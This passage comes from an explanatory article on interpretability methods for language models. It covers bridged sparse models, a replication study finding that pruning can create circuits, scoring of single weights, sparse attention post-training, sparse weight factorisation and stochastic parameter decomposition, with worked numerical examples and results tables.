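The dense models' failure on long lists suggests that they use a similar method, but they could also fail for another reason. Gao's team connected a sparse model to a particular dense one by training the sparse model together with a set of bridges. A transformer alternates between attention and layers of ordinary neurons, and a bridge comes before each of these steps. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. The encoder applies a linear map and keeps only the largest results, while the decoder is just a linear map.

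The dense model stays fixed. Training adjusts the sparse model and the bridges to lower the sum of four errors:

- the sparse model's error in predicting the next token;
- the difference between the translated activations and the real ones, in both directions;
- the KL divergence from the dense model's output when the dense model runs up to some point, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the calculation;
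- the same divergence when the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

A student that matched only the outputs would usually do badly on the last two, because the other network couldn't use its intermediate activations. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense steps. A four-layer model has eight steps, which gives 256 mixtures. The team used only the mixtures that switch once between sparse and dense.

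Bridges compare the two models only between steps. Suppose one step of the dense model computes |x| with two neurons, while the sparse model uses one neuron and the residual stream's direct connection. The activations before and after this step could match perfectly, in which case no bridge would reveal the difference.

The team tested the bridges by steering a dense four-layer model. They chose a channel in the sparse model that seemed to represent a feature, calculated how its activation would change if the feature changed, and used a bridge to translate this change into the dense model. Suppose the channel is 2 after a double quotation mark and −2 after a single one, so replacing double with single changes it by −4. If the bridge translates each unit of the channel into (0.1, −0.3) in two of the dense model's channels, the team would add (−0.4, 1.2) to those channels' activations.

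In the first test, the dense model read a string that began with a double quotation mark. Steering the quote channel towards "single" steeply raised the probability that the model would close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second test, the model read a line ending in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line. The team steered a channel that distinguishes such lines from ones like `while True`, which need a colon. This raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply.

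These tests intervene on the teacher itself, so they are better evidence about it than matching outputs would be. They show that the bridge can find a direction in the dense model that affects the intended feature, but not that the dense model computes the feature with the same few connections as the sparse one. The team picked both channels by hand and calls the results preliminary.

Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little speed from skipping scattered zeros. Gao's team considers it infeasible to interpret a leading model completely this way. They suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those that involve deception. OpenAI also proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing dense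 models instead of training sparse models from scratch.

### Circuits that pruning created

A circuit can be small, readable and accurate even if the full model doesn't use it. Earlier work found that masks could make networks with random weights do well on vision tasks. In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the OpenAI experiments on models trained on simple stories to see whether the pruning had the same problem.

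The main result largely held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

The researcher then gave the pruning method a nonsense task. The original task was to continue a sentence such as "when Rita went home," with "he" or "she". In the new version, the right continuation was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. Pruning can therefore produce behaviour by choosing what to delete, although this circuit was larger than the one for the real task, which had about 10 nodes.

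Even on sensible tasks, the circuits did not always work like the full model. In one circuit, an attention head that attends to the name in the full model spread its attention evenly over all tokens. The circuit still worked because pruning had kept only value nodes that respond to names, so attending to other tokens did no harm. In another circuit, a node was negative for women's names, but in the full model the same node was positive for men's names. Another node detected questions only after pruning.

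The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also find the right pronoun by choosing the one that didn't match the second name. The full model was right on 89% of these sentences and still on 81% when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on that shortcut. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched.

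Part of the problem comes from a step that rescales activations to a standard size. Suppose some nodes add 0.1 in favour of the right answer in a model whose activations have an overall size of 10. If pruning reduces that size to 0.2, the rescaling makes the same contribution 50 times as strong, so a few nodes can do what originally took many. Keeping the scale at its original value led to larger circuits, which handled same-gender sentences better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

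The replication set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao's team set them to their average values. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits. The researcher later thought that averages might have been more faithful, even though they meant using about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The OpenAI circuits may therefore be more reliable than the replication's. The bracket circuit in particular has independent support, because it predicted failures of the full model, which an artefact of pruning would be unlikely to do.

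The replication shows that a small circuit can have a low loss without showing how the model works. It is not evidence against sparse training itself, because a better pruning method might still find smaller circuits in sparse models than in dense ones.

One proposed remedy is to change how researchers delete components. If two components cancel, as the last two neurons do in the six-neuron network for |x|, deleting both leaves the output unchanged, so pruning can treat both as unused. A test that deletes random subsets of the supposedly unused components will soon delete one without the other, which changes the output. An adversarial test is stricter and uses an algorithm to search for the subset whose deletion changes the output most. Random tests would probably miss a rare subset that matters, since even 30 components have over a billion subsets.

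Gao's team had already acknowledged that its circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a related test in which an irrelevant node may take any value it has on other inputs.

Stricter tests can make the explanation longer. For example, a description of how the six-neuron network works should include the cancelling pair, even though the smallest network for |x| doesn't need it.

### Explaining one weight at a time

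Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested sparse training by studying single weights, rather than circuits, in the neuron layers of four language models. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

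To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and then only where it applies. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. If keeping it only in the other places reduces the increase to 0.0008, those places account for 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

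| Model | Weights that passed one check on new text | Weights that passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| The replication's sparse model of stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| The replication's dense model of stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a public dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an abstract of the same work, gives the rates from the single check. The stricter test widens the gap between sparse and dense models because most of the dense models' passes depended on which text the researchers happened to use. The rates also changed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

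Some results gave more detail than a description of a whole neuron would. For example, one neuron in the OpenAI model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights had separate rules, including rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

These rules explain when a weight matters but not what it computes. They also describe a sparse model that has no dense original. Even in the best case, about 85% of the nonzero weights had no rule that passed the strict test, although some of these weights may follow patterns that short rules about neighbouring tokens cannot express.

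### Making an existing model's attention sparse

Another approach starts from a trained dense model and continues training it with a sparsity penalty. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does this for attention but leaves the weights dense. Each attention head has a binary gate for every pair of tokens, and information passes between the two tokens only if the gate is open. The probability that the gate opens depends on the query and the key.

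Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss close to a target. The penalty on open gates automatically rises when the loss is below the target and falls when it is above. The researchers also added a term that keeps the new model's outputs close to the original's, which makes the new model a student that starts with its teacher's weights.

In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, only 0.22% of the attention connections stayed active, with a target loss of 3.50, up from the original's 3.48. In OLMo-7B, which has seven billion weights, 0.44% stayed active and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The circuits were also smaller: it took 61 attention heads in the original GPT-2, but nine in the sparse version, to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer when copying a sequence of letters. Across the other tasks, the sparse models' circuits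 had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

These circuits describe a reorganised model. Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two versions of GPT-2 on two tasks and found that only 40–50% were the same. The overlap among individual connections was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for heads matched at random. The team says the method is meant to reorganise the computation, not to preserve the dense model's circuits.

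People can therefore use the sparse model to form hypotheses about the original, but roughly half of its important heads would differ from the original's. Its main advantage is that it could replace the original, since it performs nearly as well and each version took no more than two weeks to train on a single processor.

### Factoring the original's weights

A matrix with no zeros can sometimes be written with far fewer numbers. For example, if a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs and all 10,000 of its weights are 1, one intermediate unit can instead add up the inputs and send the total to every output, using only 200 connections.

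*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to trained language models. The method approximates each weight matrix W as a product AB, where A and B both consist mostly of zeros. A connects each intermediate unit to a few inputs, and B connects it to a few outputs. The method improves A and B in turn, keeping only a set number of nonzero entries in each. By default, it minimises the error on activations from a sample of text, so AB approximates W best on inputs that the model encounters in practice.

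When replacing a single matrix, the method needed less than 1% as much text as trained replacements such as transcoders to reach the same fidelity, and its circuits had fewer connections. Both results held for one matrix in GPT-2 and one in Qwen3.5-27B. Exact factorisations without zeros gave larger circuits, so the advantage came from sparsity and not just from having intermediate units.

The errors add up when every matrix changes at once. The team replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start:

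| Model | Text used (tokens) | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored GPT-2 | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| The same after fine-tuning | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Trained to be sparse from the start | 2.9 billion | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

This takes much less training, but the models keep about 32% of the original number of weights, compared with 0.1% in OpenAI's sparsest models. The comparison therefore does not show that factoring could produce circuits as simple as the one for quotation marks. Yan and colleagues also find circuits by ranking the units, keeping the top-ranked ones and setting the rest to their averages. They check that removing the selected units harms performance, but do not use random or adversarial deletions.

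Before fine-tuning, the factors approximate the original's weights, so they can help explain it to the extent that the approximation is good. Fine-tuning keeps the same connections but changes their strengths to predict text better rather than to match GPT-2. The team doesn't report how closely the internal steps of the fine-tuned model, which has a loss of 3.44, still follow the original's.

One of their experiments did test the original directly. They used the input direction of a single intermediate unit to edit the original GPT-2 so that it would favour "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". The edit raised the logit for "down" relative to "left" by 0.216 and had almost no effect on seven unrelated prompts. For the same increase, it had fewer side effects than an edit based on a random unit, but more than an edit calculated directly from the model's activations on that prompt.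 The unit gives some control over the original, but a researcher who wanted only this edit would not need the factorisation.

### Splitting the original's weights into parts

Parameter decomposition stays closer to the original because its parts add up to the original's weights. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

- first output = 3x₁ + x₂
- second output = x₁ + 3x₂

The layer's weights are dense, with all four nonzero, but the layer is the sum of two simpler parts. One part adds the inputs and sends twice the total to both outputs. The other takes the difference x₁ − x₂, adds it to the first output and subtracts it from the second. If both inputs are 1, the difference is zero, so only the first part contributes. If the inputs are 1 and −1, the total is zero, so only the second does.

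Real networks have far more parts, and an algorithm has to find them. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) says the first method of this kind was impractical because it took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. The paper's own version tested the parts with random deletions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version, VPD, which adds an adversary.

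Like the two parts in the example, each part in VPD reads one weighted sum of a layer's inputs and writes it to the outputs in fixed proportions. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Training works as follows:

1. Add up the parts of each matrix. Keep whatever they fail to reproduce as a remainder, so that the total always equals the original matrix.
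2. For each token, use a second network to give every part an importance between 0 and 1. The remainder always has an importance of 0.
3. Multiply each part by a number between its importance and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays as it is, and one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from nothing to full.
4. Choose these numbers at random in some runs. In others, let an adversary choose them to make the output as wrong as possible.
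5. Adjust the parts and the second network to keep the output close to the original's, with penalties on high importance, on parts that are important too often, and on a large remainder.

The rule in step 3 also discourages creating a separate part for every context, because such parts would overlap and restoring several at once would make the output too large. VPD used about 6,500 to 7,000 parts when the team gave it anywhere from half to four times the usual number, whereas the number transcoders used grew almost in proportion to the number available.

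The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. VPD split the model's 24 matrices into about 10,000 active parts, of which an average of 205 were important for any one token. The next table shows how well the model predicted text when the other parts were left out. The last column gives the fraction of its training that the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

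| Parts kept | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each part at a random strength between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The parts together therefore reproduce the original well, but the few hundred that the method selects for each token leave out some of what the model learned. The rest matter more than their importance of 0 implies.

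After the adversary had searched for the worst strengths for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original's output was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, so the decomposition fails when the adversary searches for long enough. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance would not necessarily be desirable, but they have no agreed threshold for calling a decomposition faithful.

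The parts nevertheless reveal structure in the original that inspecting its attention heads could miss. One head in the second layer attends mostly to the previous token, and several other heads also attend to recent tokens. The team traced this behaviour to one part of the query matrix and one part of the key matrix, both extending across the heads. Deleting the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while deleting other query parts had little effect. As a further test, the team used the parts to manually edit how the model predicts emotions.

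Of all these methods, VPD has the most direct claim to explaining the original model, because it neither retrains the model nor approximates its weights. But when Yan and colleagues used it to replace a single matrix in GPT-2, the standard version never reached the fidelity they required to compare circuits. In a summary of the work, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the VPD team acknowledges that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token.

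The same summary reports that adversarial deletions were important for identifying which parts the model used on a given prompt. The team thinks this casts doubt on most other methods of finding circuits, because those methods delete components at random or look for the largest set they can remove without changing the output.
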